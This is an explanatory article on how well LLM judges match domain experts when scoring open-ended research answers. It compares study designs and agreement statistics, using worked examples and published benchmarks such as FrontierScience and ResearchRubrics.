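# Agreement between LLM judges and domain experts on open-ended research answers, and what expert score changes show

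## What is compared when an LLM judge and an expert score the same research answer?

An LLM judge, sometimes called an autograder or autorater, is a large language model that scores another AI system's answer. Developers and testing institutes use LLM judges mostly for work that a simple program can't mark, such as a plan for an experiment or several pages of physical reasoning. They usually defend the scores by citing agreement with domain experts, people with professional or doctoral-level knowledge of the field.

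Studies that report agreement between LLM judges and experts differ in what they compare. In some, the experts score the answers without seeing the judge's scores. In others, they review the judge's scores and change the ones they disagree with. The agreement may be on single points in a marking scheme, on total scores, or only on which AI system scored highest. A figure such as "95% agreement" means little unless the reader knows how the experts scored the answers and which results were compared.

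People act on these scores. Capability evaluations now include long answers. For example, Anthropic reports results on long-form virology tasks in the biological-risk section of a February 2026 system card. LLM judges can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) proposes using its own judge this way. Such a reward does not train a model to get right what the judge misses.

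### Why an answer key fails

An open-ended research answer is a long answer to a research question. It has no single correct wording and often no single correct content. Answers to short questions are easier to mark because the marker can check them against a key.

In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explain why the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses such tasks. They tested models from late 2024, so their results are out of date, but their argument has held up better. Short questions with one right answer test what a model knows, but not whether it can reason and plan well enough to guide someone through a complicated experiment. The best test of that is a human uplift study, in which one group works on a task with an AI model while a control group has only the internet. However, these studies are slow and expensive, and new models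 come out often.

AISI's long-form task is a compromise between the two. The model has to write step-by-step instructions for reaching a goal, which would take a human expert several hours, and an LLM judge scores the result. One task asks for a petunia that resists a pesticide and does not spread the resistance to other plants. A good plan puts the new gene in the chloroplasts, small compartments in the plant's cells that are inherited through the maternal line, so pollen is unlikely to carry it. Competent experts would plan the remaining steps differently depending on their experience, budget and laboratory equipment, so no answer key could match every workable plan.

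The usual substitute for exact matching is a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain or avoid, with points for each item. For each item, or criterion, the marker decides whether the answer meets it, fails it or earns partial credit. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of 98 scientific workflow tasks, uses rubrics instead of exact matching on the ground that discovery often requires interpretation and justified assumptions. A rubric can also bring the judge's scores much closer to the experts' scores. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, the correlation between the judge's scores and expert grades was 0.204 without the rubric and 0.627 with it, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly.

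### The Research set of FrontierScience

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a science benchmark from OpenAI with two parts. The Olympiad questions ask for a number, an expression or a short phrase, which the judge compares with a reference answer. The Research questions are open-ended. Forty-five scientists wrote them as pieces of real research that should take at least three to five hours, and at least two other experts reviewed each one. The team published 60 of the more than 200 questions, twenty each in physics, chemistry and biology.

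Every Research question has a rubric worth ten points. Wang and colleagues describe the rubric items as pass/fail conditions, although several of their printed rubrics split an item into halves or thirds. An answer that earns at least seven points counts as a success.

The judge is GPT-5. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), which announced the benchmark, says a model is used because expert marking of every response, though ideal, is "not scalable". GPT-5 receives the question, the answer and the rubric, with instructions to reason through each item, add up the points and finish with a single number. The instructions also tell it to apply the rubric, which a scientist wrote, rather than its own opinion, even if the answer looks right and the rubric looks wrong.

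In the same announcement, OpenAI printed part of a marked rubric for a question about phthalocyanines, a family of dyes. It shows six one-point items. Five are marked, with one full point, two half points and two zeros, for a total of 2 out of 5. The full rubric has ten points, so the answer can still pass with a 7 if it gets full marks on all the remaining points. If one of the half points were a zero, the highest possible score would be 6.5, and the answer would fail.

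With results that sensitive, it matters how closely GPT-5's marks follow an expert's. For Research questions, Wang and colleagues required that model judgements "did not meaningfully differ" from human judgements when using the rubric, and their guidelines told question writers to keep the gap between human and model grading to half a point overall. But they do not report how many answers or experts were involved, give any statistic, or say whether the humans saw the model's mark first. Readers therefore have a design target and an assurance, but no measurement they can evaluate. Half a point can also decide whether an answer passes, because the pass mark is seven and the tolerance allows one grader to give 6.5 and the other 7.

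### One answer, scored twice

Here is an invented example, small enough to follow from the first mark to the verdict. The question is why a certain estuary loses its oxygen every summer, and how one could test the explanation. An AI system answers:

> Fertiliser from nearby farms feeds algae in spring. When the algae die they sink, and the bacteria that break them down use up the oxygen near the bottom. Warm water also holds less oxygen. One could test this by measuring oxygen at several depths every week from April to October and comparing wet years, when more fertiliser washes in, with dry ones.

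The judge and an expert mark it separately on the same ten-point rubric.

| Criterion | Points | Judge | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names nutrients from the land as the cause of algal growth | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Explains that bacteria use up oxygen as they break down dead algae | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Explains that a light surface layer keeps oxygen from mixing downwards | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Notes that warm water holds less oxygen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
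| Proposes oxygen measurements at several depths through the season | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proposes a test that separates the effect of nutrients from that of layering | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **6** |

With a pass mark of seven, the judge passes the answer and the expert fails it. They differ only on the last criterion. The answer does propose a comparison, and a wet year does bring more fertiliser. But a wet year also brings more fresh river water, which floats on the salt water and strengthens the layering. Both causes increase together, so the comparison cannot separate them, and a marker has to know something about estuaries to notice this.

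In some benchmarks, a single mark can carry more weight than this. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents in simulated laboratories, each task has a few core items, and a run that misses full credit on any of them scores 0 out of 100. A judge and an expert who differ on one core item could therefore give the same report 90 and 0. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) has "blockers", criteria that act as gates for scientific validity but don't add to the numerical quality score. FrontierResearchBench, a benchmark of scientific workflows in *Apodex 1.1* (2026), counts a task as passed only if it receives full marks.

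### Independent scoring and score review

In independent scoring, the expert scores the answer without seeing the judge's score or reasoning, as in the estuary example. In score review, the expert sees the judge's score, often with its reasoning, and accepts or changes it.

Suppose a study of 100 answers finds that "experts agreed with 95% of scores". Under independent scoring, this means that the experts and the judge separately gave the same score to 95 answers, while under score review it means that the experts left 95 of the judge's scores unchanged.

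An expert who accepted all 100 of the judge's scores without reading the answers would produce perfect agreement in a score review study. In independent scoring, the same expert would have to guess each score on a ten-point scale, and the guesses would often differ from the judge's scores. Most experts are more conscientious, but even a careful one may accept a score that they would not have given. The expert who gave the estuary answer a 6 might well have accepted an 8 if it came with a note that comparing wet and dry years varies the supply of nutrients. Seeing a score may also pull the expert's own judgement towards it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring.

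Having experts review the judge's scores is still useful. Experts also skip sentences, so part of the disagreement in independent scoring is their own error, and the judge's reasoning may point them to something they missed. Each change they make also identifies a particular score they consider wrong. However, a review can't show what score the expert would have given without seeing the judge's.

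Published studies don't always make clear whether experts scored answers independently or reviewed the judge's scores. In *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), a physics benchmark, five physics-trained experts "reviewed" 100 evaluation cards. Despite that word, they probably scored independently, because the paper's description of the cards lists the evidence from the AI system's submission, the physical context, the criteria and the accepted alternative routes, but not the automated decision.

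In AISI's check, Pencharz and colleagues took answers that the judge had scored at 5 out of 10 or better, the threshold for a "feasible" plan, and asked two human experts to grade a random five per task. On the petunia task, the experts lowered more than 70% of the scores in this small sample. A common reason was that the judge tended to accept a generic vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant, although the rubric required the plan to name one explicitly. Pencharz and colleagues do not record whether the experts saw the judge's scores. Because every answer had already passed, the check could find undeserved passes but not undeserved fails. The 70% figure is therefore a reason to doubt the judge's passes on this task, but it is not the judge's overall error rate.

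Studies also differ in what the experts judge by. AISI's experts followed the rubric closely rather than using their own discretion, so agreement means that the judge applies the rubric as a specialist would. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) instead had three annotators each rate 20 outputs from 0 to 4 for how faithfully the whole output reconstructed a human reference, then compared the average rating with the score from a checklist. This comparison tests the checklist as well as the judge. If the two scores disagree, the judge may have misapplied the items, or the items may not add up to what people mean by a faithful reconstruction.

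### Three levels of agreement

In the estuary example, the judge and the expert agree on five of the six criteria, or 83%, but they differ by two points on the total and disagree on whether the answer passes. Suppose a second AI system wrote a weaker answer, which both of them scored at 5. They would then agree on which system did better. A study could report any of these results as "agreement with experts".

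The smallest unit of comparison is a single criterion. In *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure*, experts gave usable decisions on 192 criteria and agreed with the automated decision on 81.8% of them. They agreed on 75.9% of the criteria that concerned a task's essential requirements. The researchers chose scientifically consequential criteria that an expert could assess from the card, so these figures may not hold for the rubrics as a whole. They also distinguish agreement on criteria from the overall level a submission reaches, which depends on further conditions.

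When only whole-answer scores are compared, errors can cancel out. A judge that wrongly gives two points on one criterion and wrongly withholds two on another will still match the expert's total. FrontierScience's judge ends its response with only a total, so comparing it with experts item by item would require extracting the marks for each item from its reasoning. Whole-answer agreement also depends on the measure used. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) had three evaluators score 60 answers with the judge's own rubric. The judge's scores differed from the human scores by an average of only 0.75 points out of 10, but the correlation between the two was weak, at 0.34. This can happen when most answers receive similar scores, because the judge can then stay close to the human scores even if it is poor at telling better answers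 from worse ones.

The third level is the ranking, and some studies rank answers to a single question. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), for example, measures how closely AI scores for research proposals match a human panel's, and separately counts how often the AI and the panel pick the same best proposal. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* also compares rankings. It found that people's rankings correlated better with a judge that had a rubric for each task than with one that had only the general instructions given to the human participants. The rubric judge and the people still disagreed on several tasks.

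Benchmarks mostly rank whole systems, and a judge can be quite wrong without changing the ranking. If it gives every answer one point too many, the order of the average scores stays the same. Errors that are larger for some systems than for others can change the order. On the Research set of FrontierScience, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 tied at 25%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reports about 19% for GPT-5.1, 18% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16% for Grok 4. With 60 questions, each question is worth about 1.7 percentage points, so the gap between GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 is less than one question. GPT-5 was also both the judge and one of the two leaders. AISI's method allows for a panel of judges from different model families to avoid bias. The FrontierScience results don't show that GPT-5 favoured models from its own family, but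 Wang and colleagues publish no ranking by expert marks that could rule it out.

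## Which statistics measure agreement, and why do they give different pictures?

Whatever level a study compares, it has to summarize the agreement between two sets of marks as a single number, and that number depends heavily on the formula. Common formulas can give results from 0.50 to 0.93 for the same table of marks because they measure different things.

### Two hundred criteria

Suppose an expert and an LLM judge independently mark the same 200 criteria. The expert marks 180 as met and 20 as unmet. The judge agrees on 178 of the 180 and on 8 of the 20.

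| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert: met** | 178 | 2 | 180 |
| **Expert: unmet** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | 190 | 10 | 200 |

Percent agreement is the share of criteria on which the two marks match.

Percent agreement = (178 + 8) / 200 = 93%

The judge agreed with the expert on 93% of the 200 criteria but missed 12 of the 20 failures that the expert found. A judge that marked every criterion as met, without reading the answers, would have agreed with the expert on 180 of them, or 90%, only three percentage points less. The University of York's *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of teaching notes, gives a similar example in which an observer who always answers "No" agrees 80% of the time with a colleague who answers "No" in 80 of 100 cases.

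### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, the best-known chance-corrected statistic, subtracts the agreement that two markers would reach if their marks had nothing to do with each other. With A for the observed agreement and E for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

E is the share of criteria on which the expert and the judge would agree if each kept their own rate of "met" marks but assigned them independently. The expert marks 90% of the criteria as met and the judge marks 95%, so both would mark "met" on 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 of them and "unmet" on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. The sum is E = 0.86.

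kappa = (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.07 / 0.14 = 0.50

Chance alone would give 86% agreement, and the judge gained half of the remaining 14 points. For the judge that always outputs "met", observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is zero.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead.

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is the probability that two marks drawn at random from the pool of all marks differ. The pool here holds 400 marks, 370 "met" and 30 "unmet", so this probability is 2 × 370 × 30 / (400 × 399) = 0.139. The observed disagreement is 14 / 200 = 0.07, and alpha is 1 − 0.07 / 0.139 = 0.50. With two markers and a full table, alpha adds little to kappa. Researchers use it because it can measure consistency across a whole group of markers, whereas kappa compares two, and because it also works with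 missing marks and numerical scores.

### PABAK and AC1

Two other statistics were designed for tables like this one, in which one mark is much commoner than the other. PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, replaces E with 0.5, as if "met" and "unmet" were equally common. For two marks the formula then shrinks to:

PABAK = 2A − 1 = 2 × 0.93 − 1 = 0.86

PABAK contains the same information as percent agreement, on a scale that puts 50% agreement at zero. Any table with 93% agreement has a PABAK of 0.86, including one in which the judge misses all 14 failures among 200 criteria.

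Kilem Gwet's AC1 is a subtler correction. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) bases it on the idea that agreement is due to chance only when at least one marker is guessing. Nobody can observe how often the markers guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the two marks. If m is the average share of "met", the estimate is 4m(1 − m), which is 1 when the marks split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. Because a guess between two marks produces agreement half the time, AC1 replaces E with G, which is half that estimate.

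G = 2m(1 − m)

AC1 = (A − G) / (1 − G)

Here m is the average of 0.90 and 0.95, or 0.925, so G = 2 × 0.925 × 0.075 = 0.139. AC1 is (0.93 − 0.139) / (1 − 0.139) = 0.92. A large majority of "met" ratings raises kappa's correction for chance agreement but lowers AC1's, because Gwet treats such an uneven split as a sign that there was little guessing.

### Giving the rare mark equal weight

Macro-F1 does not correct for chance agreement. It is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each mark. A mark's F1 score is twice the number of criteria to which both markers gave that mark, divided by the total number of times the two markers used it.

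F1 for "met" = 2 × 178 / (180 + 190) = 0.96

F1 for "unmet" = 2 × 8 / (20 + 10) = 0.53

Macro-F1 = (0.96 + 0.53) / 2 = 0.75

The average measures how well the judge reproduces both marks when the 20 failures together count as much as the 180 successes. The 0.53 is worth reporting separately because it is the only figure so far that concerns failures alone.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that even Macro-F1 depends too much on how common each mark is. They prefer balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the "met" marks the judge gets right and the "unmet" marks it gets right. In the example, balanced accuracy is (178/180 + 8/20) / 2 = 0.69.

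The choice of statistic can determine which judge a developer picks. Collot and colleagues describe two judges tested on 1,000 items, of which 8.3% were violations. The first caught 76% of the violations, while the second caught 57% but raised fewer false alarms. The second scored higher on Macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68), and the first scored higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). In their 100,000 simulated comparisons, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked AI systems best 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for Macro-F1 and 67.5% for percent agreement.

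Their argument uses simple algebra. Suppose an AI system truly meets a share x of the criteria. The judge in the table marks 98.9% of the met criteria as met, and also 60% of the unmet ones, so it reports a share of 0.989x + 0.60(1 − x). When x rises by ten percentage points, the reported share rises by only 3.9 points. A better system would still score higher, but most of its lead would disappear. The multiplier, 0.989 − 0.60 = 0.39, is called Youden's J. Balanced accuracy, (J + 1) / 2, is the same quantity on a different scale.

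All this assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on both systems and that the expert's marks are the truth. Collot and colleagues say that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known, which is fair for their purpose. But experts can be wrong about research answers, so a statistic that treats the judge and the expert alike has some merit there.

The judge that marks everything as met shows how each statistic behaves when there is no judgement behind the marks at all.

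| Statistic | What it measures | Judge in the example | Judge that always marks "met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often the marks match | 93% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | How much of the possible gain over chance two markers achieve | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How consistent any number of markers are, beyond chance | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| PABAK | How often the marks match, with 50% set to zero | 0.86 | 0.80 |
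| Gwet's AC1 | Agreement after removing an estimate of lucky guesses | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Macro-F1 | How well the judge reproduces each mark, averaged over both | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | Share of each mark the judge gets right, averaged over both | 0.69 | 0.50 |

An AC1 of 0.89 looks excellent, and here it belongs to a judge that never read the answers.

### Why skewed marks pull the figures apart

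The statistics differ much less on a set split evenly between met and unmet criteria. If a judge gets seven of 100 met criteria and seven of 100 unmet criteria wrong, percent agreement is still 93%, but kappa, PABAK and AC1 are now all 0.86, and Macro-F1 is 0.93. This judge catches 93 of the 100 failures, while the judge in the first table catches 8 of 20 with the same percent agreement.

In the skewed table, the 180 met criteria account for nearly all the agreement. They also make the agreement expected by chance high, so each disagreement lowers kappa more. One extra mismatch in 200 lowers kappa by about 0.01 on the even set and roughly 0.04 on the skewed one.

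Skew also makes it risky to assume that a figure from one set of answers will hold for another. Suppose the judge in the first table still misses 60% of failures and wrongly fails about one met criterion in 90, but now grades answers from a weaker AI system that fails half the criteria. Percent agreement drops from 93% to 69%, AC1 from 0.92 to 0.44 and kappa from 0.50 to 0.39, because there are more failures for the judge to miss. Only balanced accuracy stays the same.

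Readers can check for skew when a study reports both percent agreement (A) and kappa, because rearranging the kappa formula gives the agreement expected by chance, E = (A − kappa) / (1 − kappa). *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and finds percent agreement 34 to 41 points above kappa for every judge. It attributes the gap to balanced labels. But its best judge has agreement of 0.849 and kappa of 0.511, so E is 0.69, which contradicts that explanation because evenly used labels can't produce an E above 0.50.

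*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, makes the opposite error by citing a study with 0.80 agreement and a kappa of 0.59 as an example of one rating dominating. The agreement expected by chance (E) in that study is 0.51, about what two evenly used ratings would give. Even without skew, 80% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.6.

### Is kappa unfairly low or usefully severe?

Kappa's critics are right that it can change with how common each answer is, even when the markers' accuracy stays the same. Two markers who are each right 95% of the time, whatever the true answer, and who make their mistakes independently, agree on 90.5% of items. The formula in the University of York notes gives them a kappa of 0.81 if half the items are truly "met", 0.61 if 90% are, and 0.14 if 99% are.

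In an example from Gwet, two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. The raters agree on 94.4% of the people, yet Scott's pi, a statistic closely related to kappa, is slightly below zero. Gwet calls this contrary to intuition and concludes that these statistics estimate chance agreement badly when a trait is very rare or very common. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 when one outcome exceeds 60%. By that rule, kappa would be unsuitable for most rubrics that a strong AI system largely satisfies.

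Kappa's defenders would argue that a value near zero is correct for the same 125 people if the purpose was to find the negatives. One rater called two people negative and the other called five different people negative, so they did not agree on any of the negatives.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, show how far the two statistics can differ. Two raters who each call 90% of cases positive must agree on at least 80% of cases, even if they never call the same case negative. At that minimum, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke trace this result to AC1's chance-agreement term, G = 2m(1 − m). If two independent raters each call a proportion m of cases positive, G is the probability that they *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which Vach and Gerke find counterintuitive.

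A rare label does not necessarily make kappa low. *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025) describes a case in which two annotators looked for claims among the 667 sentences of a paper. One marked five sentences and the other six, with four in common. Each marked fewer than 1% of the sentences, but kappa was still 0.72 because they mostly picked the same ones.

Researchers have made opposite choices about whether to use kappa on skewed data. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and reports percent agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) chooses kappa over F1 because it expects imbalance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and percent agreement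 together so that readers can distinguish erratic judging from an effect of the formula.

For rubric marks, the defenders of kappa have the stronger argument. People use a judge largely to find where an answer falls short, and a statistic that gives 0.89 to a judge that finds no failures is a poor check on that. But the critics are right that a low kappa doesn't prove a judge is bad. If the judge in the first table had caught 12 failures instead of 8, a change of four criteria out of 200, kappa would have been 0.68 instead of 0.50. Kappa is therefore also an imprecise estimate when the sample contains few failures. The count of failures caught, 8 of 20, is more informative than any of the coefficients.

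Verbal labels make the confusion worse. Many papers describe kappa using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary. Authors now apply the same labels to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. Vach and Gerke specifically object to this practice. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), agreement on the same 908 double-marked items is "fair" based on a kappa of 0.28 and "almost perfect" based on an AC1 of 0.82.

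### The annotation check in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) shows how such a gap can arise. The study examines how AI agents reason during scientific tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each step in an agent's record, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence, and drew links between the steps. Three domain experts then checked the labels and links in 25 records.

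The experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of 2,492 paired marks. Kappa was 0.067 and PABAK 0.853. Ríos-García and colleagues explain that kappa is low because nearly all the marks were "correct", and they rely on PABAK as the more informative figure. (The appendix itself mixes the measures up at one point, giving the 92.6% as the PABAK.)

The reported percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct the counts. One expert rejected 39 of about 542 step labels and a colleague rejected 4. They disagreed on 43 labels, the sum of their rejections, so they never rejected the same one. The same was true of the links between steps, where they rejected 56 and 1 and disagreed on 57. PABAK reflects these two experts' agreement that Claude was nearly always right, while kappa reflects their failure to agree on any case where it was wrong. The third expert overlapped somewhat with the stricter of the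 two, with kappas of 0.197 and 0.233.

A critic of kappa could fairly reply that 4 rejections are too few to show much. We would expect the 4 and the 39 to overlap on less than one label by chance alone. The check therefore supports the claim that experts seldom object to Claude's labels, but gives little evidence that they can agree on which labels to object to.

The study reports agreement between the experts and Claude only as a percentage, 95.7%. The experts were accepting or rejecting labels that Claude had already assigned, so this is a score review and the 95.7% is an acceptance rate. Kappa would not help here because Claude's entry would be "correct" for every label, which makes kappa zero whatever the experts decide.

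Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that Claude performs within the range of human experts, because its 95.7% agreement with experts is higher than the 92.6% agreement between experts. But the comparison favours Claude, because an expert disagrees with Claude only on the labels that this expert rejects. Two experts who reject different labels disagree with each other on both sets of rejected labels.

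### Scores on a scale

Graders usually give whole answers a score rather than marking them "met" or "unmet". Exact agreement is a crude measure for scores because it treats scores of 6 and 7 as just as much of a disagreement as scores of 1 and 9.

Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap.

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap observed / average squared gap expected by chance)

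Weighted kappa measures how well two markers avoid large disagreements, compared with markers whose scores are unrelated. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses it for a score with ordered levels and uses ordinary kappa for its other scores.

Weighted kappa depends heavily on the weights chosen. In the University of York notes, a doctor and a health visitor each rate the health of 366 people as poor, fair, good or excellent. Ordinary kappa is 0.13. Weighted kappa is 0.23 if disagreements are weighted in proportion to the gap between the two grades, and 0.35 if they are weighted by the square of that gap. Merging the four grades into two raises ordinary kappa to 0.31. The raters' original judgments are the same in all four calculations, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless its weights are reported.

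Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and it has two common versions. Pearson's divides the covariance of the scores by the product of their standard deviations. Spearman's does the same with ranks, so it measures only whether the markers put the answers in the same order. Neither changes if one marker is consistently more generous than the other.

| Answer | Expert | Judge |
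|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 |

Both correlations are a perfect 1, although the judge scores every answer two points higher than the expert does. With a pass mark of seven, the judge passes two answers and the expert passes none. Quadratic-weighted kappa is only 0.50 because it takes the size of the gaps into account. The average squared gap is 4, compared with 8 when every expert score is paired with every judge score, so kappa is 1 − 4/8 = 0.50. For continuous measurements, *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) recommends the concordance correlation, which measures how far the pairs lie from the line where both scores are equal. It is also 0.50 here.

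*Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45.

Two simpler statistics show how large the gaps are, in points. Both start by subtracting the expert's score from the judge's.

mean absolute error = average size of the gap, ignoring its direction

mean signed error = average gap, counting its direction

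In the table of five answers, the mean signed error and the mean absolute error are both 2. If a judge instead misses by +3, −3, +2 and −2 on four answers, the mean signed error is zero, because the errors cancel, while the mean absolute error is 2.5. The judge's average score would be exactly right even though every individual score was wrong. That might not matter to a developer who needs only the average, but it would matter to anyone who relies on individual scores.

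Comparing a judge's mean absolute error with its mean signed error shows how one-sided its errors are. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared human ratings with those of two small, older models. LLaMA-3-8B had a mean absolute error of 27.7 points and a mean signed error of +23.0, and Qwen2.5-7B had 18.6 and +9.5. Half the sum of the two errors is the part of the absolute error that comes from scores that are too high, which is about 92% for LLaMA and 76% for Qwen. Subtracting a constant from every score would therefore reduce LLaMA's error more than Qwen's, but it would not change their low correlations with the human ratings, 0.28 and 0.34.

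Some studies instead report how often the judge's score is within one point of the expert's. This rate depends mostly on the length of the scale. If two markers choose scores at random, they land within one point of each other 26% of the time on a scale from 0 to 10, 52% on a scale from 0 to 4 and 78% on a scale from 1 to 3. On the three-point scale, a judge that always gives a 2 is within one point of every expert on every answer.

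### Percent agreement in *Judging the Judges*

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about percent agreement in this field. It had 13 judges, eleven language models and two simple text-matching rules, mark nine language models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The models are long out of date. Thakur and colleagues chose an easy task on purpose. Three people who marked a sample of the answers almost always agreed, so any remaining disagreement probably came from the judge.

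Percent agreement was high for nearly every judge and barely separated good judges from bad ones. Llama-3 8B agreed with the human marker on well over 80% of answers, but its Scott's pi was only 0.59. This judge scored all nine models too high, by 13 points out of 100 on average and by 26 in the worst case.

Thakur and colleagues also report that judges with more than 90% agreement could give scores that were off by more than ten points. On one set of right-or-wrong marks, the totals can't differ by more than the share of marks in dispute, so 93% agreement limits the gap to seven points. The larger gaps are possible only if a judge's agreement is averaged over several evaluated models and the gap is for just one of them, on which the judge does worse than its average.

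They prefer Scott's pi to kappa because kappa calculates chance agreement from each marker's own share of "correct" marks. If a judge says "correct" too often, kappa therefore adjusts for part of the difference that the researchers want to measure. Scott's pi uses the average share for both markers. In the 200-criterion table the choice barely matters, since pi also rounds to 0.50.

Thakur and colleagues report every score from every judge, which makes it possible to calculate the signed and absolute errors. The rank correlations below are averages they calculated over random subsets of six models.

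| Judge | Scott's pi | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | −1.2 | 1.9 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 | +2.7 | 2.7 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | +10.1 | 10.1 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | +2.1 | 9.9 | 0.71 |

Gemma 2B has a smaller average signed error than Llama-3 70B, although it is by far the worst judge of the four. It scored one model 17 points too high and another almost 16 too low, so its errors largely cancelled. Mistral 7B's scores were off by about as much on average, but always in the same direction, and it ranked the models as well as GPT-4 Turbo did.

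Mistral matched the human ranking of the models better than the gaps between their scores. It scored the strongest model less than 5 points above its human mark, and one of the weakest more than 18 points above. The best and worst models were 35.5 points apart in the human marks but only 27 apart in Mistral's.

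## How closely do LLM judges match experts who score independently?

When people mark long research answers without seeing the LLM judge's marks, the judge agrees with them on between about 75% and 95% of the criteria. The choice of judge does not fully explain this range, since agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the bottom in one study and near the top in another.

The studies report different statistics, but most of the figures convert to a common scale. Suppose the judge and the expert each mark a share p of the criteria as met, and they disagree on a share d of all criteria. In that case:

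F1 for "met" = 1 − d / (2p)

F1 for "unmet" = 1 − d / (2(1 − p))

kappa = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))

The average of the two F1 scores then works out as:

Macro-F1 = (1 + kappa) / 2

Balanced accuracy equals Macro-F1 in this case too. If one marker uses "met" more often than the other, the conversion is only approximate. In the earlier table of 200 criteria, for example, the formula holds for kappa and Macro-F1, but balanced accuracy is six points lower.

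### ResearchRubrics

Deep research agents are AI systems that search the web over many steps and then write a long report. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them, from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, on 101 prompts on subjects from machine learning and history to consumer purchases. People wrote all 2,593 criteria, 20 to 43 per prompt. One person drafted each prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both people were satisfied, and a third made final adjustments.

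Sharma and colleagues use "expert" to mean someone with a strong background in science or engineering who chose subjects they were familiar with, not necessarily a specialist in the field of each prompt. Nine "expert annotators" then marked the 303 reports. The study uses their marks as the ground truth, which suggests that they worked independently, but it's unclear from the description of the comparison whether they could see the judges' marks.

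The judges were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. They and the annotators marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Each cell below gives two Macro-F1 scores, the first with met/unmet marks and the second with partial credit.

| Judge | Perplexity's reports | Gemini's reports | OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 / 0.54 | 0.73 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.55 |
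| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 / 0.56 | 0.76 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.56 |

With met/unmet marks, the Macro-F1 range of 0.72 to 0.76 corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.43 to 0.52. The agents met about half to three fifths of the criteria by weight. At that rate, a Macro-F1 of 0.74 means the judge and the annotator disagree on about one criterion in four, or six or seven of the 26 in a typical rubric here. The top figure of 0.76 comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro marking the reports of Google's own agent. On the other two agents' reports, Gemini did no better than GPT-5.

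These are also the most relevant figures for the marks GPT-5 gave on FrontierScience, for which Wang and colleagues published no agreement statistic. FrontierScience uses different rubrics, so GPT-5 may match experts more or less closely there.

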